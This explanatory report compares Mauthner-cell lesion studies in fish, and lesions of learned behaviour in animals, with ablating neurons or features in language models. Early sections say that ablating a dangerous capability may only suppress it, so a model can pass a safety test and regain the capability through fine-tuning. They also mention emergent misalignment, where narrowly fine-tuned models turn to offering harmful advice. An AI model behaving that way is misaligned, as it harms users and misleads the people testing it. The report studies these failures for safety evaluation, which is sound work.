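# Whether removing one neuron or feature can erase a learned behaviour: evidence from the Mauthner cell and from language models

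## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

The Mauthner cells are a pair of giant neurons in the hindbrain of most fish and many amphibians, one on each side, that set off the animal's fastest escape. A sudden sound or touch makes one of the cells fire, and a single electrical impulse, or spike, is enough to trigger the escape. The spike crosses the midline, runs down the spinal cord and makes the muscles on the far side of the body contract about two milliseconds after the cell fires. The fish bends into a C, away from the threat, then straightens and shoots forward, a movement biologists call a C-start. Zebrafish larvae also make slower, long-latency C-starts, which *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* (2019) describes as weaker, more variable and driven by smaller neurons.

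For decades biologists treated the Mauthner cell as the standard vertebrate example of one neuron controlling one behaviour, but fish still escaped after experimenters destroyed it. *Command and the Neural Causation of Behavior* (1988), a dissertation on goldfish, reported the full range of escapes in animals that had lost both Mauthner cells. Stimulating the cell alone also produced a weaker bend than a real threat does. These findings led to the common view that the Mauthner cell is neither necessary nor sufficient for escape, because other cells take over. Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020) overturned part of that view in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain*. They found that fish permanently lose their fastest escapes when the cell's axon, its long output fibre, is removed along with its body.

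Like a fish's brain, a language model is a network of many simple parts, and researchers can often find a single part whose activity tracks a particular behaviour. A fish can still escape after losing its giant neuron, so one might predict that a model would keep the behaviour after researchers delete that part.

A developer might find the part of a model that seems to carry a dangerous capability, such as help with building a weapon, delete it, see the model fail a test of that capability, and release the model. If the prediction is right, the failed test is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The worry is greatest for models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further on a small set of examples, because the same method that adds a harmful trait could also restore a deleted one. The inference from fish to models could still fail, because the fish finding may be wrong or may not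 apply to language models.

### Command neurons, necessity and sufficiency

The term "command neuron" dates from a 1964 paper on the crayfish by Wiersma and Ikeda, and for years biologists applied it to almost any cell that produced a behaviour when stimulated. Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss encountered a problem with this usage through a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia*. They recalled in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990) that stimulating this cell never evoked any behaviour and only altered activity already under way. Some colleagues were nonetheless calling the matching cells in related molluscs command neurons.

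In *The command neuron concept*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1978) proposed a strict definition of a command neuron as one "both necessary and sufficient for the initiation of a given behavior", along with three tests. First, the experimenter records the cell while a stimulus produces the behaviour, to learn its normal firing pattern. Second, the experimenter removes the cell. If the stimulus no longer produces the behaviour, the cell is necessary. Third, the experimenter fires the cell in its normal pattern. If the complete behaviour follows, the cell is sufficient.

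Petrol is necessary for driving a car, because the car will not move without it, but it is not sufficient, because a full tank alone does not make the car move. If a hallway lamp has a switch at each end, either switch is sufficient to light it, but neither is necessary, because the other still works. A command neuron would be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, like the switch on a lamp that has only one.

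Experiments that only remove a part can mislead us about what it does. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, compare petrol with the accelerator pedal. Taking away either one stops the car, so removal doesn't reveal that pressing the pedal harder makes the car go faster while adding more petrol does not. Similarly, ablating part of a language model can stop a dangerous behaviour simply by wrecking the whole model.

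A cell or brain structure is only ever sufficient for a behaviour under certain conditions. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, points out that a brain structure "sufficient" for a mouse's cries can produce them only if the mouse has lungs. More seriously, the effect of activating a cell depends on the state of the circuits downstream, which experimenters seldom measure. Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) found that command-like neurons descending from the brain generate behaviour by recruiting larger networks of other descending neurons. Anderson and Sternberg reply that biologists already understand "sufficient" as shorthand for the result of an experiment on an otherwise intact animal. That seems a fair defence as long as readers keep the conditions in mind, and this report uses "sufficient" in that limited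 sense.

A finding of "not necessary" is also conditional. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, an article on memory research, discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had concluded that it was unnecessary for recalling a memory, yet activating it can be sufficient for recall. The article concludes that such an area is dispensable only under a defined set of conditions.

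Few cells pass both tests. The blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018) cites a critical review of the concept that counted only three, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. Many authors therefore prefer the term "command-like", which *CaMPARI2 enables stimulus-locked whole-brain activity mapping at cellular resolution* (2026) uses for the Mauthner cells.

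Kupfermann and Weiss also used the term "command system" for a group of neurons that passes both tests together although no member passes alone. The result can therefore depend on how many neurons are tested together. Anderson and Sternberg give the example of two neurons that control feeding in the fruit fly. Activating one might be enough to start feeding, but stopping it might require silencing both. The Mauthner cells raise the same difficulty because they also come as a pair.

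### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this in layers, and for each token it carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from one layer to the next. In a mid-sized model, this list has several thousand numbers. Each component of the model computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

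Attention heads and artificial neurons do most of this computation. Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from a name early in a sentence to a later pronoun that refers to it. Artificial neurons work at one position at a time. Each one multiplies the numbers in the stream by a set of weights fixed by training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to get a single number, its activation *a*. The neuron then multiplies a fixed pattern, the list of numbers *w*, by its activation and adds the result, *a* × *w*, to the stream.

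A list of several thousand numbers can also represent an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a *direction* is one axis in that space. The pattern a neuron adds is one direction. Many useful directions don't correspond to any single neuron. For example, subtracting a model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones gives a direction that may separate the two. A few directions together span a *subspace*.

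Researchers look beyond neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, they train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on recordings of the model's activity. It learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions and rebuilds each recording from only a few of them. These directions are called *features*, and each tends to stand for one thing, such as religion or a programming error. An experimenter can set a feature to zero and see how the model's text changes. The *unit* in a removal experiment is whatever the experimenter removes as one piece, which can be a neuron, head, direction or feature.

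This freedom to choose the unit is the weakest point in the comparison with fish. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a biological neuron is a real object, which scientists can measure and manipulate, and that researchers gave the artificial neuron the same status without justification. It adds that simulating one biological neuron can take 1,000 artificial ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) grants major differences between evolved and engineered networks, but holds that researchers intervene on parts of both for the same purpose, to find out which mechanisms produce a capacity. These views are compatible, because the logic of a removal experiment carries over from fish to models even though the Mauthner cell has no obvious counterpart among a model's units.

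Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and it can ordinarily adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight tables. A table *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536. The rank is the number of directions along which the adapter can change the table's output, so a rank-1 adapter can change it along only one. Removing a behaviour learned this way may require deleting much less than removing one learned in the main training, although the behaviour still depends on the rest of the network.

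### Three ways to ablate a unit

Ablation means removing or neutralising one part of a brain or network and measuring what changes. Experimenters ablate a neuron in a fish by killing the cell, and a unit in a model by replacing its activation with a chosen value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many texts. Swap ablation sets it to the unit's activation on a matched text with the opposite answer, such as a false statement in place of a true one.

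Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Let *a* be the unit's activation on the original text and *a′* its activation on the matched text. The midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a′*)/2 and the contrast is Δ = *a′* − *a*. Overwriting the activation with a value *v* then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the unit no longer distinguishes the two texts, and at λ = −1 the swap is complete.

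Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and averages 2 over a large collection of texts. On the true statement, mean ablation gives a dose of about −0.3, a little past neutral, while zero ablation gives about −1.7, further than a full swap. On the false statement, zero ablation gives about +1.7, which strengthens the neuron's original signal instead of removing it, because zero is an extreme value for some units, including this one.

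For large groups of neurons, the choice of ablation method often matters little. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ablated the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models and got similar results with all three methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) selected groups of neurons by two procedures and scored how necessary each group was. With one procedure, the score was 0.49 under both zero and mean ablation; with the other, it was 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. Two models in that study showed a clear gap, with scores of 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation but 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation.

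A negative result is harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) identified neurons in BERT, an older language model, that help distinguish machine-written text from human writing. The machine-written text came from six generators. For five of them, mean ablation of the chosen neurons cut accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, hardly more than ablating random neurons did. The study treats this as a lower bound on the neurons' importance, because mean ablation can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. In a different test that kept the network closer to its normal states, the neurons did prove partly necessary.

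Research on language models also uses the idea of a command system. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests whether small groups of neurons are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Its group for the plural ending "-s" has nine neurons across seven layers, and its group for copying text from earlier in the prompt has seven neurons across four layers.

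### What a deletion is supposed to remove

A *capability* is something a model can do under some conditions, while a *disposition* is what it tends to do under ordinary ones. Archerfish show how the two can differ. They shoot insects off overhanging leaves with jets of water, then use a rapid C-start to reach the prey's landing spot before their competitors. Schuster (2023) reports in *The archerfish predictive C-start* that when experimenters moved each fish of a group to its own tank, the fish kept shooting down insects but after a time stopped making C-starts. The C-starts returned once the group was back together. Anyone who tested only the isolated fish would have recorded the behaviour as missing, although the fish could still perform it.

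A language model's knowledge of how to write working attack code is a capability, and its tendency to offer harmful advice unprompted is a disposition. Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples starts to behave badly across many subjects, is mainly a change in disposition. An ablation that stops the bad behaviour may leave all of the model's knowledge intact.

*Suppression* stops a behaviour from showing, whereas *removal* takes away what produces it, so the behaviour does not return easily. Fish routinely suppress their own escapes through habituation, a simple form of learning in which zebrafish larvae respond less and less often to a repeated harmless sound. *A single base pair substitution in zebrafish* (2024) notes that the startle threshold returns to its baseline given enough time. The corresponding check for a model is a retraining test, which measures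 how fast the lost capability returns during a short run of further training. If a model fails every question after an ablation but recovers after a few minutes of training, the ablation only suppressed the capability.

The fish's escape is also innate. *Celsr3 drives development and connectivity of the acoustic startle hindbrain circuit* (2024) describes a circuit that assembles in the embryo and produces fast escapes in larvae five days after fertilisation. Experience changes how readily the fish startles, but the fish does not have to learn to escape. A language model acquires all its behaviour through training, and anyone with the weights can train it again after a deletion, whereas a fish that has lost its Mauthner cells cannot repeat its embryonic development. Lesions of learned animal behaviours are therefore a closer match for the language-model case than lesions of the escape.

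## Lesion experiments on the Mauthner cell

The view that fish can escape without the Mauthner cell comes from lesion experiments, begun around 1980, on goldfish and zebrafish larvae. Experimenters destroyed one or both cells, startled the fish and recorded up to three things: how often it responded, how soon it began to move (its latency) and how fast it bent. A lesion can change one of these without changing the others, so the statement that a fish "still escapes" can describe quite different results.

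### The early lesions and the case against the cell

In 1980 Kimmel's group used radiation to keep the Mauthner cell from developing in zebrafish. In 16 larvae that lacked one Mauthner cell, the group compared 40 responses toward the side that the remaining cell controls with 36 toward the other side. Strong, short-latency C-starts were almost absent among the 36, but a few of these responses matched those toward the first side. Two of three larvae with no Mauthner cells also made a few high-performance C-starts. Kimmel's group concluded that the cell makes a fast escape much more likely, and left open whether a normal larva can ever make one without it. Later work cited the experiment as evidence that losing the cell has only a small effect, which doesn't fit the near-total loss of strong, short-latency C-starts.

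Eaton's group reported in 1982 that goldfish still made fast starts after Mauthner lesions, and attributed these to other neural pathways. According to Schuster, other laboratories later kept finding at least some escapes as quick and powerful as normal ones. Some biologists also doubted that the cell's speed gave fish much advantage. Hecker and colleagues cite the argument that starting about 4 milliseconds sooner would move a fish only a few millimetres further. On that view, the giant cell might exist for some other reason, such as switching off competing movements.

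The leading candidates to substitute for the Mauthner cell were its homologues, MiD2cm and MiD3cm, two pairs of smaller neurons with the same general form in other segments of the hindbrain. In *Laser ablations reveal functional relationships of segmental hindbrain neurons in zebrafish*, Liu and Fetcho (1999) killed the Mauthner cell and its homologues in larvae, then aimed stimuli at the head or the tail. Killing the Mauthner cell alone affected escapes from tail stimuli but not from head stimuli. Killing all three types of cell eliminated short-latency, high-performance escapes from both, so the three together looked like a command system.

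Zottoli, Newman and Rieff (1999), in *Decrease in occurrence of fast startle responses after selective Mauthner cell ablation*, found that goldfish that had lost both Mauthner cells made fast starts significantly less often than control fish. They suggested that the Mauthner cell's spike brings other brainstem neurons, already primed by the situation, to the point of firing. They did not conclude that the cell commands the escape by itself.

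Researchers then found more possible substitutes for the Mauthner cell. *Evidence for a Widespread Brain Stem Escape Network in Larval Zebrafish* notes that larvae still make escape-like movements after a laser has killed the Mauthner cell and both homologues, though at much longer latency. To find other neurons that might contribute, researchers filled the cells that run from the brainstem to the spinal cord with a dye that reports calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. A large majority of the identified cells responded at short latency to a gentle tap on the head. This calcium imaging shows that many neurons are active around the time of an escape, but not that any of them can cause one. Still, the emphasis had moved from one cell to many, and Eaton, Lee and Foreman (2001) titled their review *The Mauthner cell and other identified neurons of the brainstem escape network*.

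The case against sufficiency rested on the weaker bend that follows stimulation of the Mauthner cell alone. Kohashi and Oda (2008), in *Initiation of Mauthner- or Non-Mauthner-Mediated Fast Escape*, found a likely reason for it. They imaged the cell and its homologues in zebrafish larvae during escapes, and found that the escape was stronger when a Mauthner cell fired together with a homologue than when it fired alone. So the cell seems to be sufficient for a quick C-shaped bend but not for a full-strength escape, and later lesion work has not changed that conclusion about sufficiency.

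### The axon that outlived its cell

Most experimenters who lesioned the Mauthner cell had checked that its cell body was gone, but not its axon, and nobody knew how long the axon would last without the cell body. Hecker and colleagues, at the University of Bayreuth, set out to watch the axon decay while testing the same fish's escapes.

Hecker and colleagues used zebrafish larvae with little pigment and fluorescent Mauthner cells, so that they could see the cells in the living animal under a microscope. On the fifth day after fertilisation they focused a laser on the cell body for 136 seconds. The larvae then swam freely, apart from short sessions in a gel 6, 20 and 44 hours later, when the researchers photographed what was left of the cell. Between these sessions they startled the larvae with single pulses of vibration from a small speaker and filmed them at 3,000 frames per second. They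 chose a vibration that also activated the homologues, so that these supposed substitutes could act if they were able to.

Each Mauthner cell bends the body in only one direction, so a larva that has lost one cell can serve as its own control. If the laser had made the larva ill, its escapes would have suffered in both directions. Five larvae lost one cell completely, including its axon. They made 43 escapes toward the side that depended on the missing cell and 138 or 150 toward the other side (the article gives both numbers). Escapes that could use the surviving cell matched the 862 escapes of 18 untreated larvae in both latency and probability. Escapes that would have used the missing cell were much later and rarer, and the delay was on the expected side in all five larvae.

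The photographs made a finer comparison possible. Next to the cell body lies the axon's initial segment, the short stretch where a neuron normally starts its spikes. Hecker and colleagues sorted escapes by how much of the relevant cell remained:

| What remained of the cell | Escapes (larvae) | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 258 (9) | Short |
| Initial segment and axon, no cell body | 15 (4) | Short |
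| Axon beyond the initial segment only | 22 (7) | Long |
| Nothing | 77 (13) | Long |

Larvae that lost the body of the Mauthner cell could therefore still make fast escapes if the axon's initial segment survived, although they responded much less often. Once the initial segment was gone, fast escapes stopped, whether or not the rest of the axon remained. The remaining escapes came substantially later in every individual, and the fish turned far more slowly.

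Fifteen escapes from four larvae are limited evidence that the headless axon works normally. The evidence for the loss is better. In a broader comparison, Hecker and colleagues compared 406 escapes made with an initial segment with 100 made without one, and none of the 100 was both quick and powerful. Rare exceptions are still possible, since if each escape were an independent trial, the result would be compatible with a true rate of quick, powerful escapes of up to about 3%.

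The drop in performance followed the state of the initial segment rather than the time since surgery. Time could have explained the drop, because larvae without an initial segment had on average lived longer with their injury. But the segment disappeared at different times in different larvae, at least 20 hours apart, so the two explanations can be separated.

The Mauthner cell's axon can work without the cell body because some of the cell's input, notably from the spiral fibre neurons, arrives directly at the axon's initial segment, and these connections outlast the cell body. Losing the cell body may even make them more effective. An intact cell body is so large that it probably draws off much of the current arriving at the initial segment, so removing it would leave more current to start a spike. Hecker and colleagues propose this as a likely mechanism but did not measure it.

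They also tested whether a growing fish can make up for the loss. They raised larvae that lacked one Mauthner cell alongside untreated siblings, and at least five months later they startled the adults with a loudspeaker under the tank. The experimenters did not know which fish had lost a cell, or on which side, until they killed the fish and looked for the missing axon in slices of the trunk. The 13 adults in the analysis received 1,880 stimuli. The team measured 515 escapes, including 353 in which the fish could use the remaining cell and 162 in which it could not. Fish escaped far less often without a usable cell, and when they did, they turned later and more slowly. The fast escape on the affected side had not recovered after months of growth, even though a larva rebuilds much of its body and nervous system in that time.

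The loss is permanent only if the whole cell is gone. A Mauthner axon can regrow after being cut if its cell body is still alive, and Schuster notes that it does so rapidly when the cut is near the front of the fish.

The last experiment tested whether escaping milliseconds later made larvae more likely to be caught by a predator. In each of 11 tanks, a hungry damselfly nymph, a natural predator of zebrafish larvae, spent seven hours with four larvae that had lost both Mauthner cells and four untreated ones. The nymphs caught significantly more of the larvae without Mauthner cells. In 13 further tanks, the same laser had instead destroyed two neurons in the cerebellum of four of the eight larvae, and the nymphs caught these no more often than the untreated larvae. Another 23 tanks held only untreated larvae, which survived about as well as the larvae in the cerebellar control.

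The older calculation about a few millimetres was therefore wrong, at least for this predator. A nymph strikes at a target, so a fish that starts late is much more likely to be caught. Hecker and colleagues accept that speed may help less against fish that suck in their prey, where earlier studies had found no benefit. Losing the Mauthner cells made larvae slower and raised their risk of capture, but some still survived.

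### How much of the older evidence the axon explains

Hecker and colleagues reviewed the earlier lesion studies and offered two reasons why the effect had gone unnoticed. The first was that most of the studies had not removed the whole cell. Every laser study reported an intact axon during the behavioural tests, and some groups tested so early that even parts of the cell body may have survived. For the 1980 study of irradiated zebrafish, they blamed strong side effects of the treatment.

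They also point to a parallel in the retina, where neurons called starburst amacrine cells help compute the direction in which an image moves. In a 1997 experiment, direction selectivity survived laser ablation of these cells, so they seemed unnecessary. In 2001 another group removed them with a genetic method that was shown to eliminate the whole cell, and the retina's processing of direction was impaired. As in the fish, pieces of the cells had probably survived the laser treatment and were still contributing.

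Some later studies kill the Mauthner cell with a method less likely to leave parts of it behind. In *A forward genetic screen identifies Dolk as a regulator of startle magnitude* (2021), the Mauthner cells carried an enzyme that turns a drug into a poison. The experimenters gave the larvae the drug for 24 hours, imaged them again to confirm the ablation, and tested their behaviour later. A poison made inside the cell should reach all of it, but only an image of the axon can show whether any of the axon survived.

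The surviving axon is a good explanation for much of the older literature, but it cannot account for the few fast escapes that Kimmel's group saw in larvae with no Mauthner cells. In those fish the cells had never formed, so there were no axons to survive. Side effects of radiation might explain these escapes, although damage more naturally explains missing escapes than unexpectedly good ones. A brain that develops without the cell might also wire itself differently from one that loses the cell on day five.

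Liu and Fetcho's result is even harder to explain by a surviving Mauthner axon. Head stimuli still triggered escapes after they killed the cell body, but those escapes stopped when they also killed the homologues with the laser. If the axon had been driving the escapes, they should have continued. Perhaps the larger lesion also damaged the axon or its inputs. Hecker and colleagues warn that a lesion which also hits the spiral fibres will hide what the axon can do. The simpler reading is that the homologues can drive a fast escape when something touches the head. Hecker and colleagues startled their larvae with vibrations, so they did not test that case.

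The main finding would be more secure if another laboratory repeated the full experiment. Schuster's review restates it, but this is not independent confirmation because he was the senior author of the original experiment. He also suggests that a Mauthner spike starts the archerfish's C-start toward falling prey as well. He bases this on the anatomy of the archerfish cell and on the zebrafish lesions, not on a lesion in archerfish.

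Two studies of mutant zebrafish lend some independent support. *Celsr3 drives development and connectivity of the acoustic startle hindbrain circuit* reports that when the *celsr3* gene is faulty, fast escapes go mainly to one side, and the side matches which Mauthner cell receives spiral fibre input. This is close to a natural version of the left-right experiment. *High Behavioral Variability Mediated by Altered Neuronal Excitability in auts2 Mutant Zebrafish* (2021), which studies a gene that controls how easily the Mauthner cell fires, proposes that an escape comes much later when only the cell's homologues fire, and fails when neither the Mauthner cell nor its homologues fire. Neither mutation removes the Mauthner cell, so both studies tell us more about its normal role than about what a fish can do without it.

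### Other routes to an escape

The best evidence for a second fast route comes from an experiment without lesions, so the objection about leftover axons does not apply. Kohashi and Oda fixed the heads of zebrafish larvae in gel, left the tails free, and touched the animals in different places while imaging the Mauthner cell and its homologues. A touch near the ear or on the tail activated both the Mauthner cell and the homologues, and a C-start followed in about 4 milliseconds. A touch on the nose produced an escape with the same movements after about 8 to 10 milliseconds. During these escapes the homologues fired several times, but the Mauthner cell did not fire. The homologues' axons are much thinner and carry spikes more slowly, which may account for the delay.

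An intact fish can thus make a vigorous escape while its Mauthner cells stay silent. The conflict with Hecker and colleagues is less direct than it first appears, because their larvae lost escapes that combined strength with the shortest latencies. The nose-touch escape is as strong as a Mauthner escape but starts several milliseconds later.

The delayed escapes that larvae make in response to sounds have a separate origin, which *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* traced by elimination. The researchers poisoned a different set of neurons in each of 28 genetically modified lines of zebrafish. Delayed escapes fell by more than half in three of the lines. The only neurons poisoned in all three were a cluster of about 20 on each side of the front part of the hindbrain. When the researchers destroyed both clusters with a laser, delayed escapes disappeared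 at every loudness they tried. After they destroyed only one, more than 80% of the delayed escapes went toward the intact side.

The larvae still made fast escapes, but fewer of them. The researchers attributed the drop to damage to neighbouring tissue, since destroying one cluster did not shift the direction of fast escapes. In recordings from intact larvae, the clusters were silent whenever the fish made a fast escape. A spot of light in the tank drew delayed escapes toward it but did not affect the direction of fast ones, presumably because a fish that moves within 12 milliseconds has no time to take the light into account.

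The preprint of *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* called the prepontine neurons "necessary and sufficient to initiate delayed escapes", but the corresponding sentence in the published article says only that they initiate them. The weaker wording fits the data, because when the researchers activated one cluster with light, the larvae responded in 54.6% of trials, and only about half of those responses began with a large bend like a C-start.

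The preprint also suggests that a fast escape shuts down the delayed pathway before it can send a conflicting command. If so, a fish without the Mauthner cell would still turn away from a loud noise, only later, because the delayed pathway would no longer be shut down. The cluster would then be producing a different escape, which the Mauthner cell normally pre-empts, rather than substituting for the Mauthner cell.

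Experimenters can also add Mauthner cells. Switching on the gene *Hoxb1b* in the wrong place gives a zebrafish a second pair, two hindbrain segments in front of the usual one (Hale, Kheirbek and Prince, *Hox gene misexpression generates functional neurons in zebrafish locomotor neural circuits*). Hale, Kheirbek and colleagues (2004) lesioned particular cells to test the extra pair's part in the escape, and showed that the misplaced neurons work (*Hox gene misexpression and cell-specific lesions reveal functionality of homeotically transformed neurons*). One might expect a fish with this spare pair to keep its fastest escapes after losing the usual pair, because the spare cells have the same thick, fast axons, which the homologues lack.

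Peichel and Zottoli, in a study of two pufferfish species, point out that bony fish have lost the Mauthner cell several times during evolution, and that few researchers have examined how this affects behaviour. According to *Development of the Acoustically Evoked Behavioral Response in Larval Plainfin Midshipman Fish* (2013), fish without the cell do startle, but often much later and without the typical C shape. These species show that a fish can manage without the cell. However, they have had a very long time to adapt and live with different predators, so they are weak evidence of what a zebrafish would lose.

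In *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush* (2021), experimenters destroyed both Mauthner cell bodies in four goldfish and then crushed the spinal cord where it joins the brain. The fish regained their balance first, and began to startle again between 61 and 253 days after the operation. A leftover Mauthner axon is very unlikely to explain the recovery, because the crush had cut it off from the brain. But the fish had months to regrow other connections through the injury, and the recovered startle may not have been as quick as the original. The adult zebrafish studied by Hecker and colleagues also had months to recover, and they continued to escape toward the affected side but never regained their speed.

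### Which escapes need the Mauthner cell

Whether the cell is necessary depends on which movements count as an escape, and laboratories use different definitions. The prepontine study classed a response to sound as fast if it began within 12 milliseconds and delayed if it began between 16 and 50. *Social Experience Regulates Endocannabinoids Modulation of Zebrafish Motor Behaviors* (2021) counted responses between 5 and 15 milliseconds as Mauthner escapes and excluded those between 15 and 40, on the ground that other circuits control them. Under the second definition, a fish that responds only after 20 milliseconds counts as not escaping.

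Such cut-offs are convenient because a camera is easier to use than an electrode, but naming a behaviour this way assumes its cause. *Electrical synaptic transmission requires a postsynaptic scaffolding protein* (2021) divides responses into "Mauthner-cell-dependent" and "Mauthner-cell-independent" bends by movement alone. In that study, mutants with faulty electrical connections between neurons startled as often as their siblings but about 2 milliseconds later, and their startles still fell into the Mauthner-cell-dependent class. Kohashi and Oda's nose-touch escapes, at 8 to 10 milliseconds, would also count as Mauthner escapes under either cut-off, although the cell never fired. (Latencies vary with the stimulus and the set-up, so the comparison is rough.) If a researcher defines the fast escape as the one the Mauthner cell drives, the cell is necessary for it by definition, and a lesion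 experiment cannot test whether that is true.

Hecker and colleagues avoided this circle by establishing which cell was missing from anatomy, and only then comparing latencies. With their result and the others, the answer for each behaviour looks like this:

| Behaviour | Is the Mauthner cell necessary? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any escape from a vibration | No | Slower escapes remained after complete removal (Hecker and colleagues) |
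| The fastest escape from a vibration, toward one side | Yes, the one cell that serves that side | Left-right comparison in larvae and adults (Hecker and colleagues) |
| The fastest escape from a vibration, toward either side | Yes, but only as a pair | A fish with one cell left still has fast escapes one way (Hecker and colleagues) |
| A strong escape from a touch on the head | Probably not | Imaging in intact fish (Kohashi and Oda) and lesions that may have spared the axon (Liu and Fetcho) |
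| The delayed escape from a sound | No; it needs the prepontine clusters | Laser lesions and recordings (*Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish*) |

According to the title of the 2020 paper, removing a single neuron abolishes an essential behaviour. This is therefore accurate for the second row but too strong for the first. The older claim that the cell is unnecessary is true of escape in the loose sense, but not of the quick, powerful start that made the cell famous and helps a larva survive an attack.

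This weakens the fish as a precedent for language models. One neuron carried the fastest escape in one direction, and nothing replaced it in the animal's lifetime. What survived was a slower behaviour that other neurons had partly produced all along. The usual lesson, that a behaviour survives the deletion of one identified unit because other units take over, is therefore incomplete. A developer who deletes a feature from a model could likewise describe the capability as lost or as surviving, depending on the test. One that requires complete, working instructions might correctly show that the capability has gone, while one that accepts any useful hint might correctly show that it remains.

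## Lesions of learned behaviour in animals

The fish's escape is innate, but for about a century biologists have also tested how brain lesions affect learned behaviour. The results vary widely. Some animals lost one memory but could still form new ones, while others lost a large area of cortex, the brain's outer layer, and behaved as before.

### Lashley's maze experiments

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley began looking for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. He trained rats on tasks such as running a maze for food and destroyed different parts of the cortex before or after training. Josselyn (2010), in *Continuing the search for the engram*, recounts that the rats did worse the more cortex they had lost, whichever part it was. Lashley called this "mass action".

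*Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes one of Lashley's experiments, in which 19 healthy rats learned the way out of a maze. Lashley then damaged between 14 and 50% of their cortex and tested whether they remembered the route. He concluded that no single area held the memory. The rats had to recover from surgery before they could run, so the deficit he measured had outlasted at least some recovery.

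The larger lesions probably impaired the rats' senses as well as their memory. Rats find their way through a maze by sight, smell and touch, and a rat that loses more cortex is likely to lose more of these senses. Josselyn adds that running a maze probably uses many brain regions, and that the memory may have been outside the cortex. Lashley also removed whole regions, which could not have revealed a memory carried by a few cells scattered among many others.

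### The learned eyeblink

In eyeblink conditioning, an animal hears a tone shortly before a puff of air hits its eye. After hundreds of trials, it blinks at the tone alone. In the 1980s, Richard Thompson's group and others traced this learned blink in rabbits to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The critical part appeared to be the interpositus nucleus, a small cluster of cells deep inside the cerebellum. *Cerebellar contribution to the regulation of defensive states* reports that lesions of this nucleus on both sides, extending into neighbouring tissue, abolished the blink in trained rabbits and kept untrained ones from learning it. Finer lesions narrowed the critical area to the front of the nucleus.

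*Translational Approach to Behavioral Learning* reports that early lesions of this kind almost abolished the rabbits' learned blink but left their reflex to the air puff unchanged. Animals can still learn the blink without their entire telencephalon, the large front part of the brain that includes the cortex, according to *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents*. The location of the damage therefore matters more than the amount for this behaviour.

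Some researchers doubt that the nucleus holds the memory. *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* cites lesion work by Welsh and Harvey in which rabbits kept their learned blinks, but the timing and size of both learned and reflex blinks were abnormal. Recordings have not settled the matter, because some laboratories found that neurons in the nucleus fire before the learned blink begins and others found that they start firing afterwards. *Functional properties of eyelid conditioned responses and involved brain centers* argues instead that the nucleus strengthens and improves a blink that other parts of the brain initiate.

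Incomplete lesions might explain some of the surviving blinks. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, warns that a spared part of the target area can support some of the behaviour, much as the leftover axon did in the fish. There is strong evidence that a normal learned blink needs this nucleus, but weaker evidence that the nucleus stores the memory. Either way, the experimenters removed a small region containing many neurons and tested the animals after surgery rather than at the moment of the loss.

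### Erasing a fear memory

A mouse that receives a foot shock after a tone will freeze when it next hears the tone. This memory depends on the lateral amygdala, but the neurons that carry it are scattered among others that do not, so a surgeon cannot cut them out. Josselyn's laboratory found a way to choose the neurons in advance by injecting a virus that raised the level of CREB, a protein that controls the activity of other genes, in a minority of amygdala neurons. In normal mice, infected neurons were three times as likely as their neighbours to be active after training or a memory test.

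In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), the laboratory used this bias to kill the neurons that had taken up the memory. Mice are normally insensitive to diphtheria toxin, so the researchers used genetically modified mice and a virus that made only the infected cells vulnerable to it. They injected the toxin after training, and the mice then froze much less at the tone. Control mice received a virus that did not raise CREB, so the toxin killed a similar number of amygdala neurons that had no special part in the memory, and these mice still froze.

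Josselyn describes several further checks:

- The toxin blocks the production of proteins, which a memory needs in order to stabilise again after recall. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment without letting the mice recall the memory before the injection, and the loss was the same.
- They tested the mice 2, 5 and 12 days after giving the toxin and found no sign of recovery.
- When they killed high-CREB neurons before training instead, the mice learned normally, presumably because the remaining neurons took up the memory.
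- When they retrained mice that had lost the memory, those mice froze as much as the controls.

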